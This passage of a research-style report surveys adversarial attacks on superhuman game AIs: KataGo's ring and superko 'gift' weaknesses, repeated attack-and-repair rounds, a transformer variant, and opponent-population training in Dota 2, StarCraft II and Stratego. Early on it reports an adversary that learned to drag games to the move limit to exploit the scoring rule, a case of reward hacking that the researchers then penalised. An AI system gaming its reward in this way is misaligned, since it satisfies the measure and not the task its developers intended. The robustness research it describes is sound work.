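All of these adversaries were developed from one that already captured rings, so they were likely to find more attacks of that kind. To look for a different kind, Tseng and colleagues started another adversary from an early version of the original, saved before it had learned to capture rings, and trained it against the December 2023 network.

Partway through training, the adversary learned to drag games out until they reached the move limit, where the training software stopped play and scored the board as it stood. This could have rewarded it for positions that only looked won because the game had ended early. When the researchers scored these games as losses, their share fell from 59% to 22%. When they penalised them more than the heaviest possible defeat, the share fell to zero. The adversary then found a new way to beat KataGo, in which KataGo gives away two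 stones and gets nothing in return.

The trick depends on the superko rule, which prevents endless repetition by forbidding a move that would recreate an earlier board position. In a row of three neighbouring points, *a*, *b* and *c*, KataGo has a stone on *b*. The adversary's stones enclose *a*, while *c* lies next to the rest of KataGo's stones. KataGo plays on *a*, which leaves its two stones on *a* and *b* with a single liberty at *c*. The adversary plays there and captures both. Its new stone on *c* has only one liberty, at *b*, so a KataGo move on *b* would capture it.

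That would restore exactly the position before KataGo gave away the stones, so the rule forbids it. The adversary then plays on *b* itself, and *a* becomes an eye. If this is the second eye of a group that was otherwise dead, the group lives. KataGo could have avoided this by connecting its stones at *c*.

The rule has two common versions. Positional superko, which applied in these games, compares only the stones on the board. Situational superko also takes into account whose turn it is. Under that version KataGo's recapture would be legal, because the adversary would be next to move, whereas KataGo was next to move when the position first arose. Even then, KataGo would gain nothing, because the exchange would only restore the earlier position.

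In a game from *Positional adversarial training*, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances reaches 98% by move 24. The adversary later plays several stones inside KataGo's territory, where correct play would capture them. KataGo first offers the adversary two stones at move 206 and repeats the offer several times without harm. Giving away stones at the top becomes dangerous at move 263, when the adversary's group there forms one eye. KataGo does so at move 344, and within three moves the adversary has captured the stones and formed a second eye. KataGo is still ahead, but it makes the same mistake on the left at move 366 and loses by 10.5 points.

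The adversary won 91% of its games against the December network at 512 visits, well above the 64 or so at which the researchers estimate this network becomes superhuman. The adversary's win rate falls sharply beyond 1,024 visits. Pelrine managed the attack against a victim with a single visit, but several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed because KataGo never offered the stones. He had to make the gift attractive enough for KataGo to play it, but not so interesting that KataGo would search the area and find the danger.

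After Wu added positions from these games to the training data, the gift adversary lost all 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

### What Wu thinks the network learned

Wu explains the gift as a case of overgeneralization. The version of the superko rule makes no difference in nearly all positions. The shape used in the attack appears fairly often in real games, but usually after a different order of moves, so the rule does not come into play and the gift is harmless. Wu found that the raw network's predictions for positions from the attack did not vary with the superko rule in force. The network's inputs include the rules and the moves that superko forbids, but it had apparently learned to ignore the difference between versions of the rule here.

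In the ring error, KataGo's evaluation changes when a stone swap breaks a ring, even though the outcome stays the same. The gift error is roughly the reverse, in that the evaluation stays the same when a change of superko rule changes the outcome. Both errors produce conflicting evaluations. Given more search, KataGo avoids giving the stones away even though the network is the same, so the network's evaluations of positions two or three moves later must contradict its initial evaluation. Because the consequences appear so soon, search corrects the gift error more easily than the ring error.

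The gift adversary won no games against the older KataGo network that the original adversary had beaten, even when that network used only four visits. Wu found that older networks also misjudged the positions this adversary exploited, so it probably failed because it had specialised in steering the December network into them.

For rings, Wu's explanation starts with how many kinds of fight can involve one. The ring can be large or small, with a big eye, a small eye or none, and its stones can be solidly or loosely connected. The group inside can be alive, dead or undecided. The ring may be in a capturing race with an outside group, and there may be another ring inside. These features combine, so just ten of them with two options each would give 1,024 kinds of fight, before counting liberties. Ordinary capturing races are just as varied, but self-play produces them often enough for the network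 to learn them decently. Rings are rare in self-play, and too little of what the network learns from ordinary races carries over to them.

On this view, the particular ring an adversary uses doesn't mean much. Once it has found one that wins, it gains little by finding others, and many more may remain. This view fits the sequence of attacks well and also explains why seeding worked for the Flying Dagger, a corner sequence that branches a lot but always starts from the same few stones.

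Wu's earlier suggestion that the network counts a ring's liberties more than once would explain all these cases with a single fault. In a post quoted in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, he estimated that such a method works on more than 99.9% of the data from natural games. Some large rings also have enough real liberties or eyes to survive, so even a wrong count can give the right answer. Seeding did not protect rings of every shape, as it should have if it had taught the network to count each liberty once. Most likely the network learned to recognise the kinds of ring it was shown and kept its old method for the rest.

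In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu calls his account of the error "definitely" unproven. His evidence includes the positions in which breaking a ring removed the error, and small networks with few layers that he had trained years before. In those networks, the effect of an eye spread only part of the way along a large group, and the network no longer rated the more distant stones as definitely alive. This supports the idea that the networks pass information along a group step by step, but it doesn't show how they add it up.

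### KataGo in 2026

The May 2024 network was the last that Tseng and colleagues attacked. KataGo began releasing stronger, larger networks that same month, but to attack those, the researchers would have had to merge a new version of KataGo into their own modified copy. Their results are therefore not direct evidence about the networks that most users have had since.

KataGo's developers have also changed its architecture, releasing the first official version to support transformer networks on 29 July 2026. The main training run began switching to them in late August, and KataGo's training site now lists a transformer as its strongest reliably rated network. The developers wrote in September that the transformers were probably still weaker than they should be because of problems in training. An earlier transformer-based Go program also lost to ring attacks, so the new architecture does not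 guarantee that KataGo can resist them.

Work on known weaknesses continued at least into 2025. An April 2025 entry on KataGo's *Extra Networks* page warns that one privately tuned network might miss fixes for blind spots as training continued through the year. The same page describes Go networks in general as weaker in positions with very large groups or capturing races. KataGo's public pages do not give the current share of training games that start from positions with rings, and they report no test of the 2026 networks against an adversary trained to beat them.

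The published ratings don't show whether the current networks would withstand a new attack. They come from games among KataGo's own networks, and although the developers use a variety of networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, none is designed to build rings or invite gifts. The results from 2023 and 2024 give some reason to expect that a new attack would succeed, since each hardened network beat the previous adversary and then lost to the next. But two more years of training may have fixed enough weaknesses to make an attack require much more computation. Finding out would require a new attack on the current networks.

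### Shin Jin-seo's win with two stones

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 in an exhibition match. The Korea Times (2026) called it the first official series win by a human over KataGo under the event's handicap format. Shin had spent months studying the program, but the newspaper describes nothing like the attacks on rings or the superko rule. It reports that he played the deciding game calmly, focusing on territory rather than aggressive fighting.

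The handicap makes this a different kind of result from Pelrine's. Shin received two stones in each game, while Pelrine had given KataGo nine and still won. Shin's two stones were worth an estimated 18.5 points at the start of the third game, which he won by 11.5, so KataGo gained an estimated seven points on him over 221 moves. He could win without finding a systematic flaw, by making few mistakes and keeping most of his lead. His estimated chance of winning never fell below 95%.

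The match suggests that the best humans are closer to KataGo than many had thought, as some analysts had expected a professional to need as many as six stones. But three games are weak evidence. A player with a 40% chance of winning each game would win such a series about 35% of the time. Shin also said he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones.

Shin also said that KataGo seems too perfect and does not take desperate risks even when it is behind. Self-play could explain this caution, since a program that evaluates its moves against replies as good as its own undervalues traps. Traps may be its best chance against a human who starts 18.5 points ahead.

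## Two further defences: repeated rounds of attack and a transformer network

KataGo's developer added positions to its training after each new attack, and the next attackers looked for something the new network had not been trained on. Tseng and colleagues tried to speed up this cycle by alternating attack and repair for nine rounds within a single experiment. They also replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer in a separate experiment, in case the weakness came from the type of network. They finished training both programs in January 2024 and judged them by three standards of robustness.

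### Three standards

Human robustness means that a program never makes a game-losing mistake that a person would have avoided. In the definition, an all-knowing observer can hand any of the program's decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The program fails if that person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally turn a loss into a win. The observer chooses the moment because the person would otherwise have to predict the program's mistakes. The win must be intentional so that lucky habits don't count. For example, some beginners rush to capture stones that are already dead, which can spoil an attack that needs those stones, but they would lose this protection once they learned that the capture was unnecessary.

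Training-compute robustness is the least computation that would produce a successful adversary. For a program $\pi$, it can be written as

$$R_p(\pi) = \min_{T \in \mathcal{T}} \{\, C(T) : \pi_T \text{ wins at least a share } 1-p \text{ of its games against } \pi \,\}$$

Here $T$ is a method of training an adversary $\pi_T$, $C(T)$ is the compute it requires, and $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of methods available to the attacker. The adversary may use no more computation per move than its victim. If $p$ is 0.5, the adversary has to win half of its games. Nobody can try every method, so a successful attack only sets an upper limit on robustness, just as an attacker's winnings in poker only set a lower limit on exploitability. Repeating the victim's own training would produce an equal opponent that wins about half the time, so the compute required when $p$ is 0.5 is never more than the victim's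 training compute. Tseng and colleagues therefore report the required compute as a share of the victim's.

Inference-compute robustness describes how quickly extra search corrects a program's mistakes. It is judged by comparison with how much the extra search helps the program against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. Suppose searching four times as much raises the program's win rate from 50% to 80% against the copy, but only from 50% to 60% against an adversary. The program then has a weakness that search corrects unusually slowly.

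### Nine rounds

The first victim was the 2022 KataGo network that the original ring-capturing adversary had beaten. In each round, the victim trained against a frozen copy of the latest adversary until its win rate levelled off. The adversary then trained against a frozen copy of the improved victim, using the same victim-play method as the earlier attacks. Both started each round from their previous networks.

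The victim played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself. It learned from both sides' moves in self-play but only from its own moves against the adversary, so the 18% supplied about 10% of its data on moves. In preliminary trials, playing at least 20% of games against the adversary often made the victim much worse against its former self, while playing 5% or less slowed its progress against the adversary. KataGo's own training run started well under 1% of its games from attack positions, because its developer cared more about ordinary play.

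Unlike in KataGo's seeded games, the adversary had to build each ring itself. This uses games less efficiently, but nobody has to select positions by hand, and any new type of ring enters the training data as soon as an adversary starts to use it.

With 256 visits per move, each victim soon beat the adversary it was training against in more than 95% of games. But they rarely won 100%, even though these adversaries played badly and relied on a single plan. All the victims remained vulnerable when they used only a few visits per move.

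### Every adversary against every victim

Tseng and colleagues also played every adversary against every victim. A grid shows the adversaries' win rates, with victims down the side and adversaries across the top, both from oldest to newest. The diagonal cells show each adversary against the victim it trained to beat, and the cells directly below them show each victim against the adversary it had just trained against. Cells further to the lower left show victims against still older adversaries, and those to the upper right show adversaries against victims from earlier rounds.

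When the victims use at least 16 visits, the numbers in the lower left are mostly low, because later victims usually beat early adversaries. If the training had gone in circles, as plain self-play does in rock-paper-scissors, later victims would have started losing to those adversaries again. The numbers in the upper right are much higher, because new adversaries usually beat old victims too.

The victims probably kept their defences because their training data still included games from all earlier rounds. The adversaries' old data had dropped out by the end of each round, but their new attacks still worked against old victims. The ninth adversary beat the victims from every round, so the weakness it exploited had been present from the start and the first eight rounds of attack had not exposed it.

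On the diagonal, the fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries did poorly once their victims used 16 visits or more. But the ninth adversary beat the same three victims even at 4,096 visits, so the victims were not robust, and the earlier adversaries' training had probably got stuck on a mediocre strategy. Tseng and colleagues had also stopped two of these training runs fairly early to save compute.

The fourth adversary had trouble because its training moved straight to a victim with 64 visits, against which it won only 3% to 5% of its games. It made progress once the researchers restarted it against a victim with four visits and gradually raised the number. They estimate that the detour wasted 420 GPU-days. The attack on AlphaZero had also needed a gradual increase in the victim's search.

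### The ninth adversary

The ninth adversary won 59% of its games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. No victim trained against it, because it was the final test. Its training took 7,337 GPU-days, including the original adversary and all the rounds before it, which is 26% of the 28,296 GPU-days used for the victim. The victim's total includes the compute used for the adversaries it trained against. By the second standard, the final victim's robustness at 4,096 visits is at most 26% of its own training compute. The adversary won less than half its games at 65,536 visits, so that result sets no limit at the 50% level, but losing 42% of games to an opponent that plays ordinary Go badly is still a poor result for a superhuman program.

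The rings varied between rounds. The first adversary got the victim to build a ring with an eye in it, and the second put a very large group inside the ring. In the fourth to sixth rounds, the adversary marked out its own territory and let the victim invade, so that the victim's stones cut off a group at the edge and formed a ring around it. The ninth adversary settled on a small diamond of four stones, which the victim surrounded with a square. The victims had to learn to defend against each variation largely from scratch, whereas a person who knew how to defend against one would almost certainly know how to defend against the rest.

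The project's page *Iterated adversarial training* describes a typical game against the final victim playing with 65,536 visits. The adversary completes its diamond near the centre on move 39, and the ring around it is complete by move 80. The adversary then lets the victim extend the ring while slowly closing in from the outside. By move 193 the adversary has encircled the ring, which can no longer be saved, and it captures the ring on move 231.

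The defence also made the program somewhat weaker in ordinary play, though it was still clearly superhuman. Tseng and colleagues estimate that at 4,096 visits the final victim was 107 rating points weaker than the network they started from, which won 66% of the games between the two.

### Two adversaries from outside the series

The ninth adversary came from the same series of rounds as its victim, but a real attacker might have access only to the finished program. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two more adversaries against only the final victim.

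The "atari" adversary started from the same early, pre-ring version of the original adversary as the gift attack. It leaves many of its own stones in atari, meaning they have only one liberty left. It also gets the victim to form bamboo joints, in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap of two empty points. These shapes are normally strong because if the opponent plays on one of the empty points, the player can take the other and keep the pairs connected.

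In a typical game, the victim forms its first bamboo joint on move 24, and several joints are part of a large ring by move 102. The adversary spends more than 100 moves surrounding this ring. From move 217, it threatens to split the joints one after another. The victim connects each time, but every connection fills one of the ring's liberties. After the victim connects on move 222, the adversary captures the whole ring. The victim could have captured one of the many adversary stones in atari instead of connecting, as a human amateur would probably have done.

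The "stalling" adversary started from the finished original adversary and trained for another 211 GPU-days. It passes on its first few moves and, in one game, places its first stone on move 9. A victim playing White could pass in reply and win at once with the points White gets for moving second, but one of KataGo's default settings prevents this. Turning the setting off defeats the trick, although Tseng and colleagues expect that training with it off would have produced a different ring attack. They don't know why passing helps, but it may give the victim an unfamiliar number of stones for that stage of the game.

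The table compares the adversaries' results against the final victim. Each adversary used 600 visits per move. The last row shows the original KataGo network with the same number of visits as the victim. A dash marks a win rate that Tseng and colleagues do not report.

| Opponent | Share of victim's training compute | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 | Wins at 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari adversary | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
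| Stalling adversary | 9% | 91% | 5% | – |
| Ninth adversary | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| KataGo before the nine rounds | 77% | – | 66% | – |

Training the atari adversary took just under 5% of the compute used to train the victim, so by that standard the victim was easy to beat at 512 visits. The adversary's slightly larger search does not explain its wins. Against victims with 512 visits, the atari, stalling and gift adversaries still won 55% to 91% of their games with only 64 visits, and 13% to 29% with no search.

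At 4,096 visits, the atari adversary nearly always lost, and further training helped little. By contrast, the original adversary had quickly extended its success against the undefended network to high visit counts. Extra search therefore protects the final victim well against the atari and stalling attacks, but much less well against the ninth adversary, which had trained against no more than 512 visits. Someone who tested only the atari and stalling adversaries could have wrongly concluded that the victim was robust at high visit counts.

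Their flat learning curves are also hard to interpret. With more training, the atari adversary might have improved suddenly, as the original adversary did after its slow start, or it might not have improved at all. Its starting point seems to have mattered, since its attack resembles that of the early version it was trained from, and it never learned the stronger strategy that the ninth adversary was already using.

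### What the cost of attacks limits

Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 used to train the victims. A victim can only train against attacks that exist, so this ratio limited how many kinds of attack it could train against. An average round took about 600 GPU-days, of which the victim used 31. If the attacks had needed a tenth as much compute, the same total would have been enough for about 60 rounds.

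Defence took little compute, but each victim had to beat only one fixed opponent and started from a network that had already taken 21,681 GPU-days to train. An attacker needs only one plan that the victim has not learned to handle, so the low compute figure does not mean that defenders have the advantage. The compute needed for attacks also affected the quality of the rounds. In the sixth and eighth, the adversaries never got beyond victims with 16 visits, and Tseng and colleagues admit that training against such weak adversaries may not have taught the victims much.

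More rounds would solve the problem only if the attacks eventually ran out or the victim began to recognise new ones by their resemblance to old ones. There is some evidence of the latter. Over the first four rounds, the victims got steadily better against an adversary they had not trained against, the one trained to beat KataGo's December 2023 network, and that adversary won only 5% of its games against the final victim. But later rounds brought no further improvement against it. The ninth adversary also won 36% of its games against the December network at 4,096 visits without having trained against it, so the two programs still shared a weakness after different kinds of adversarial training.

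Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for ways to generate varied attacks with less compute, or training against a population of opponents. They also suggest letting the program keep learning while an attacker is probing it, much as the poker program Libratus was repaired overnight between sessions. They did not test any of these ideas in their experiment.

### Is convolution to blame?

The ring attack works to some extent against at least six Go programs, including the closed-source Golaxy and FineArt. All of them use, or probably use, convolutional networks. An ordinary convolutional layer updates each point using only nearby points, so information about a distant liberty has to pass through many layers. Such a network might learn to judge a group piece by piece, as in Wu's explanation of the ring error.

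In a transformer, each layer can directly combine information from any two parts of the board. If convolution causes the error, a transformer that learns by the same self-play method should not make it. Tseng and colleagues tested this by replacing the main body of KataGo's network with a 16-layer vision transformer, a design developed for images, which treats each square of 2×2 points on the board as one unit. They kept KataGo's inputs and output layers and closely followed its training procedure. The transformer learned only from games between transformers, and none started from specially chosen positions.

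Training the transformer took 563 GPU-days, a small fraction of KataGo's compute. The transformer learned more slowly than a convolutional network and was weaker for the same amount of search. With 32,768 visits, its estimated rating was 3,863, just below the highest human rating recorded at that time, 3,877. With 65,536 visits, the estimate was 3,974.

The researchers also tested the transformer against people, using 65,536 visits. They ran the search on 64 parallel threads, which made it somewhat weaker. It reached ninth place on the Go server KGS and won two of three games against professionals. It beat Yilun Yang but lost its first game to Ryan Li, who gained an early lead with the Flying Dagger, the corner sequence that had also troubled early versions of KataGo. Li agreed to avoid the sequence in the rematch, and the transformer won. The transformer had trained without the seeded games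 that corrected this weakness in KataGo. Two networks that learned mainly by playing themselves had developed the same weakness, but one sequence in one game is not strong evidence of a common cause.

### The transformer misjudges rings too

Without any further training, the original ring adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After another 409 GPU-days of training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits, where the transformer was probably superhuman. Pelrine also beat the transformer with a ring, which he found easier than his attacks on KataGo's hardened networks.

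The attack used a lot of compute relative to the transformer's training. The further training alone took 73% as much compute as training the transformer, and the total was 467% with the original adversary's training included. A better comparison would require a transformer trained on the scale of KataGo. The experiment does show clearly that the transformer had the weakness, regardless of how much compute an attacker might need to find it from scratch.

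One game on the project's *Vision transformer* page also shows that capturing the group inside the ring, the simplest human defence, isn't enough without some understanding of the danger. The transformer completes the ring on move 248 and captures the inside group on move 255. The adversary then builds another group in the empty space. By move 283 the ring can no longer be saved, and the adversary captures it on move 335.

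Tseng and colleagues trained a ten-layer convolutional network in much the same way as the transformer, to check whether the new adversary was exploiting a weakness specific to transformers. The adversary beat this network too, though it had never trained against it. Both networks became vulnerable to ring attacks early in training, and they lost more often to the original adversary as they grew stronger through self-play. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength than the transformer, which may mean that transformers are slightly more robust.

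A transformer with more layers might still evaluate rings correctly, since following a long chain of stones could take more steps than 16 layers allow. To check this, Tseng and colleagues constructed a ring position that Black should win on an 11×11 board, where the chains are shorter. With 512 visits, the transformer estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9% on average. When they changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%. Black is winning in both positions, so this is the same kind of contradiction they had found in KataGo. With 2,048 visits, the transformer evaluated the ring correctly. Because the error also occurs on a small board, a lack of layers is a less likely explanation, but the researchers do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would solve the problem.

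### What remains as an explanation

The experiment shows that a Go program can misjudge rings even if its network isn't convolutional. It doesn't show that convolution has no effect, or that every program makes the mistake for the same reason. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, because playing against a copy of itself does little to make a program explore. But they didn't test a strong program that had learned without self-play, and the transformer shared KataGo's inputs, output layers and search as well as its training method.

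Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) made part of the missing comparison in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. They trained two ten-block networks for 19×19 Go, one fully convolutional and the other a hybrid with three transformer blocks among seven convolutional ones. Both learned from a million games between strong human amateurs, not from self-play. The researchers took positions with the ring already on the board from 24 games between KataGo and the original ring adversary, and started new games from them. Over 720 such games, the adversary beat the convolutional network 70.4% of the time and the hybrid 23.9%.

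The convolutional network's losses suggest that the weakness does not depend on self-play either. Rings are presumably rare in games between strong humans too, so a network that learns from those games also sees few examples. Weak play in a difficult position could explain the losses alone, but Ju and colleagues also had both networks predict who would own the stones in the rings at the end of the game, on a scale from 1 for Black to −1 for White. The convolutional network's mean squared error was 2.58 out of a maximum of 4, so it often predicted the wrong owner with high confidence. The hybrid's error was 1.07, which is much lower but still about the same as predicting 0, or complete uncertainty, for every stone.

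The hybrid also played better, winning 60.9% of its games against four early KataGo networks, compared with 53.6% for the convolutional network. But the test of its resistance to attack used a fixed adversary trained to beat a different program. The vision transformer had also looked fairly safe against that adversary until the adversary trained further. Ju and colleagues showed that the network's design can reduce the error, but they did not train an adversary against the hybrid, so we don't know whether it would withstand an attack designed for it.

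KataGo has supported transformers since July 2026. In *Transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, the Go analysis service AI Sensei reports that it switched to KataGo's strongest transformer within about a week of the release. It says that, with the same amount of search, the analysis is significantly stronger, with essentially the same speed and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. This suggests that the new transformers have overcome the disadvantage Tseng and colleagues found in theirs, although AI Sensei sells the service and gives no measurements.

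The new transformer networks misread ordinary fights less often, but this improvement may not extend to rings that an opponent builds on purpose. KataGo's training has included ring positions since 2022, while the vision transformer of 2024 never trained on any, so the new networks might combine the benefits of both defences. AI Sensei reports no test of this. Researchers could test it by training a new adversary against each of two networks, the current transformer and a convolutional network of similar strength, with the same share of ring positions in both networks' training, and comparing how much compute each attack needed.

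## Video games and Stratego: agents tested by human opponents

Nobody can calculate an exact best response in Dota 2, StarCraft II or Stratego. The main evidence about the weaknesses of the best-known agents in these games comes from people who played against them, sometimes in thousands of games.

In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. In August 2017 OpenAI presented a bot, trained by self-play, that beat several professionals at a one-against-one version. OpenAI then let other people play it, and some soon found ways to win, which OpenAI described in the post *More on Dota 2*. Each base sends out computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps, that normally meet the other side's creeps in the middle. A player could attack the bot's creeps as they appeared and lead dozens of them around the map while the player's own creeps advanced and wore down the bot's tower. Random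 exploration would hardly ever produce this plan, so the bot had probably never faced it in training.

### OpenAI Five's public trial

OpenAI's later program, OpenAI Five, controlled a full team. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 in a version of the game limited to 17 of its 117 characters. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), the program played 80% of its training games against its current self and 20% against past versions. The more reliably it beat a past version, the less often it played that version.

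A few days after the match, OpenAI let the public play OpenAI Five for four days in an event called Arena. Berner and colleagues report that 3,193 teams played 7,257 games and that the program won 99.4% of them. It lost 42 games to 29 teams, so 13 of the losses were to teams that had already beaten it. If all teams had been equally good and had played equally often, chance would have produced less than one such repeat. Some teams were stronger or more persistent than others, so the repeats don't prove that anyone had found a reliable trick, but a researcher looking for one should start with those games.

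The average team played only about two games, too few to search for a weakness and then test it. If players stumbled on a winning trick once in 100,000 games, the chance that nobody would find it in 7,257 games would be about 93%. The Arena therefore shows that OpenAI Five had few weaknesses that ordinary strong play would expose, but players could easily have missed a plan as unusual as the ring attack on KataGo.

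### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program, partly against opponents whose only purpose was to find its mistakes. In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time while seeing only part of the map. An early version of AlphaStar beat the professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0, but he won a later game against a new version in January 2019. He repeatedly flew a few units into its base, and each time the program turned its whole army around to meet them.

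Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) describe the final system in *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. All its agents began by imitating human games, because random play hardly ever produces a sensible StarCraft strategy. They then trained in a league with three kinds of agent:

- The main agents, one for each race, were the ones meant to play well. They trained against themselves, past members of the league and, in particular, past opponents they could no longer beat.
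- The main exploiters trained only to beat the main agents. Once one of them beat all three main agents in over 70% of games, or ran out of time, the league saved a frozen copy of it. The exploiter then returned to its starting network and looked for another weakness.
- The league exploiters trained against the whole league, to find weaknesses that many of its members shared. The league saved copies of them too, and sometimes reset them.

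The saved exploiters joined the pool of opponents from which the main agents drew. If agent $A$ wins a share $w_B$ of its games against a frozen opponent $B$, the league matches the two with probability

$$P(B) = \frac{f(w_B)}{\sum_C f(w_C)}$$

For the main agents, $f(w) = (1-w)^p$, which favours opponents that are hard to beat. For example, with $p = 2$, an agent might have three past opponents that it beats in 90%, 50% and 20% of games. Of its games against these three, it would play about 1% against the easiest and 71% against the hardest. A main exploiter that is still losing nearly every game uses $f(w) = w(1-w)$ instead, which favours past main agents of about its own strength. This serves the same purpose as the gradually harder victims in the attacks on Go programs.

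Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of the league in shorter training runs limited to one race and one map. Main agents trained without exploiters reached a rating of 1,540. Adding league exploiters raised it to 1,693, and adding main exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. They also compared whole leagues, with each using its best mix of agents against the other. On this measure, which comes closer to exploitability, the score rose from under 10% without exploiters to about a third with league exploiters and over 60% with both kinds. The exploiters therefore helped much more against the hardest opponents than one would guess from the ratings.

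In a comparison of ways to choose training opponents, agents trained by plain self-play were rated almost as high as agents that also played past opponents, but their lowest win rate against their own earlier versions was much worse. They were forgetting how to beat strategies they no longer faced.

All the opponents in these tests came from leagues of the same design, so even the most damaging of them may be far from a true best response. AlphaStar also played humans on the game's public server, where it reached the top league, Grandmaster, with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of active players. But these games could not substitute for a test against a best response, because AlphaStar played anonymously and opponents could not study it or try the same trick again.

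### Growing a population of best responses

The league is a hand-designed relative of policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. PSRO is the double-oracle method with neural networks in place of exact best responses. It starts with one or more policies for each player and repeats four steps:

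1. Play every policy against every opposing policy and record the average results in a table.
2. Treat the table as a small game in which each player's only decision is which policy to use, and choose a mix $\sigma$ of the existing policies.
3. Train a new policy against opponents drawn from that mix.
4. Add the new policy to the population.

The new policy is an approximate solution to

$$\pi_{\text{new}} \approx \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_k \sigma_k\, u(\pi, \pi_k)$$

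where $u(\pi, \pi_k)$ is the new policy's average payoff against the existing policy $\pi_k$. The rule in the second step decides what kind of training this is. An equilibrium of the table gives double oracle, equal weights give a form of fictitious play, and putting all the weight on the newest policy gives the plain self-play that goes around in circles in rock-paper-scissors.

If the best responses were exact, double oracle would eventually reach an equilibrium of a finite game, because it would add a new policy to exploit any remaining weakness. A trained network may miss the weakness, and PSRO then appears to have finished when the only evidence is that another attack failed. Lanctot and colleagues still gave a good reason to train against a population. When they trained agents in pairs and then matched agents from different pairs, the agents often did much worse, because each had learned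 to rely on the habits of its own partner or opponent.

In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) tested whether training an agent against a population of opponents protects it from new adversaries. Earlier defences had protected a victim against one adversary but not against new ones, and Czempin and Gleave suspected that the victims had faced too few kinds of opponent. They trained victims against populations of different sizes, froze the victims, and trained new adversaries against each one. Adversaries needed more training to exploit victims trained against a population, and larger populations gave more protection.

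This is direct evidence that varied opponents make a program harder to exploit, because the attackers in the final test had no part in its training. But the two environments were simple, with few variables, and the defence only made an attack take longer. The nine rounds of attack and repair in Go also used something like a growing population, and new adversaries still won.

### DeepNash and the moving reference

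In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, one of which is the flag, and learns the identity of an enemy piece only when that piece fights. An opponent who can guess the arrangement has a large advantage, so a player has to vary both the set-up and the moves. Zhang and colleagues put the number of possible game states at about $10^{535}$, far more than in Go.

DeepNash, which DeepMind presented in 2022, learned by self-play without human games and without search. Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022) describe its training method, regularized Nash dynamics (R-NaD), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. R-NaD changes the rewards of the game so that learning settles down. Each player $i$ has a reference strategy $\rho_i$, and the reward $r_i$ becomes

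$$r_i' = r_i - \eta \log\frac{\pi_i(a_i)}{\rho_i(a_i)} + \eta \log\frac{\pi_{-i}(a_{-i})}{\rho_{-i}(a_{-i})}$$

The second term penalizes the player for choosing an action $a_i$ more often than the reference does. The third rewards the player when the opponent does the same, which keeps the game zero-sum. The parameter $\eta$ sets the size of both terms. In this altered game, the players' strategies converge to a single fixed point instead of circling it. That fixed point is not an equilibrium of the original game, so R-NaD makes it the new reference and repeats the process.

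In rock-paper-scissors, for example, suppose both players' reference is 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors, which has an exploitability of 0.25, and $\eta$ is 0.2. The fixed point is then roughly 35% rock, 37% paper and 28% scissors, with an exploitability of about 0.07. Using that mix as the next reference gives a fixed point with an exploitability of about 0.03. As this repeats, the reference moves towards the even mix and the final strategy is itself close to equilibrium, whereas fictitious play needs an average over its past strategies.

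In Stratego, a neural network can only approximate these steps, so the result in small games does not carry over as a guarantee. According to Google DeepMind (2022), a perfectly unexploitable player would win at least 50% of its games on average against any opponent. DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games against strong players on the online platform Gravon in April 2022 and reached third place in the platform's all-time ranking. Despite this 84% win rate, it could still lose most games to a different opponent. R-NaD also has a mixed record where researchers can check it. It matched ordinary policy-gradient methods in only a few of the cases that Rudolph and colleagues measured.

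### A world champion looks for weaknesses

A stronger Stratego program, Ataraxos, followed in 2025. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) claim in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* that it reached a "vastly superhuman level" for a few thousand dollars. Ataraxos combines policy-gradient self-play with a second network that estimates where the opponent's hidden pieces are, and it searches ahead from likely arrangements before it moves. Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026) reports that the researchers also pushed the program to keep varying its set-ups and moves during training so that it would not settle early on one strategy.

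The training took a week on 16 Nvidia H100 processors, plus four days on four more processors for the network that estimates hidden pieces. Infobae reports that this cost under $8,000, and that the researchers estimate repeating DeepNash's training would cost $3 million to $4.5 million at current prices.

Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* dates the main test to July 2025, when Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. It won 15, drew four and lost one. The match tested for weaknesses better than most exhibition matches do. It lasted three weeks, so Niemeijer had time to study his opponent between games. According to AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, he also knew that its strategy was fixed, so a trick that worked once could work again. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion and one of DeepNash's developers, considered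 this a large handicap for the program.

A fixed strategy can still be unpredictable. If Ataraxos mixes its set-ups and bluffs well, Niemeijer could have learned its habits without finding a reliable way to beat it.

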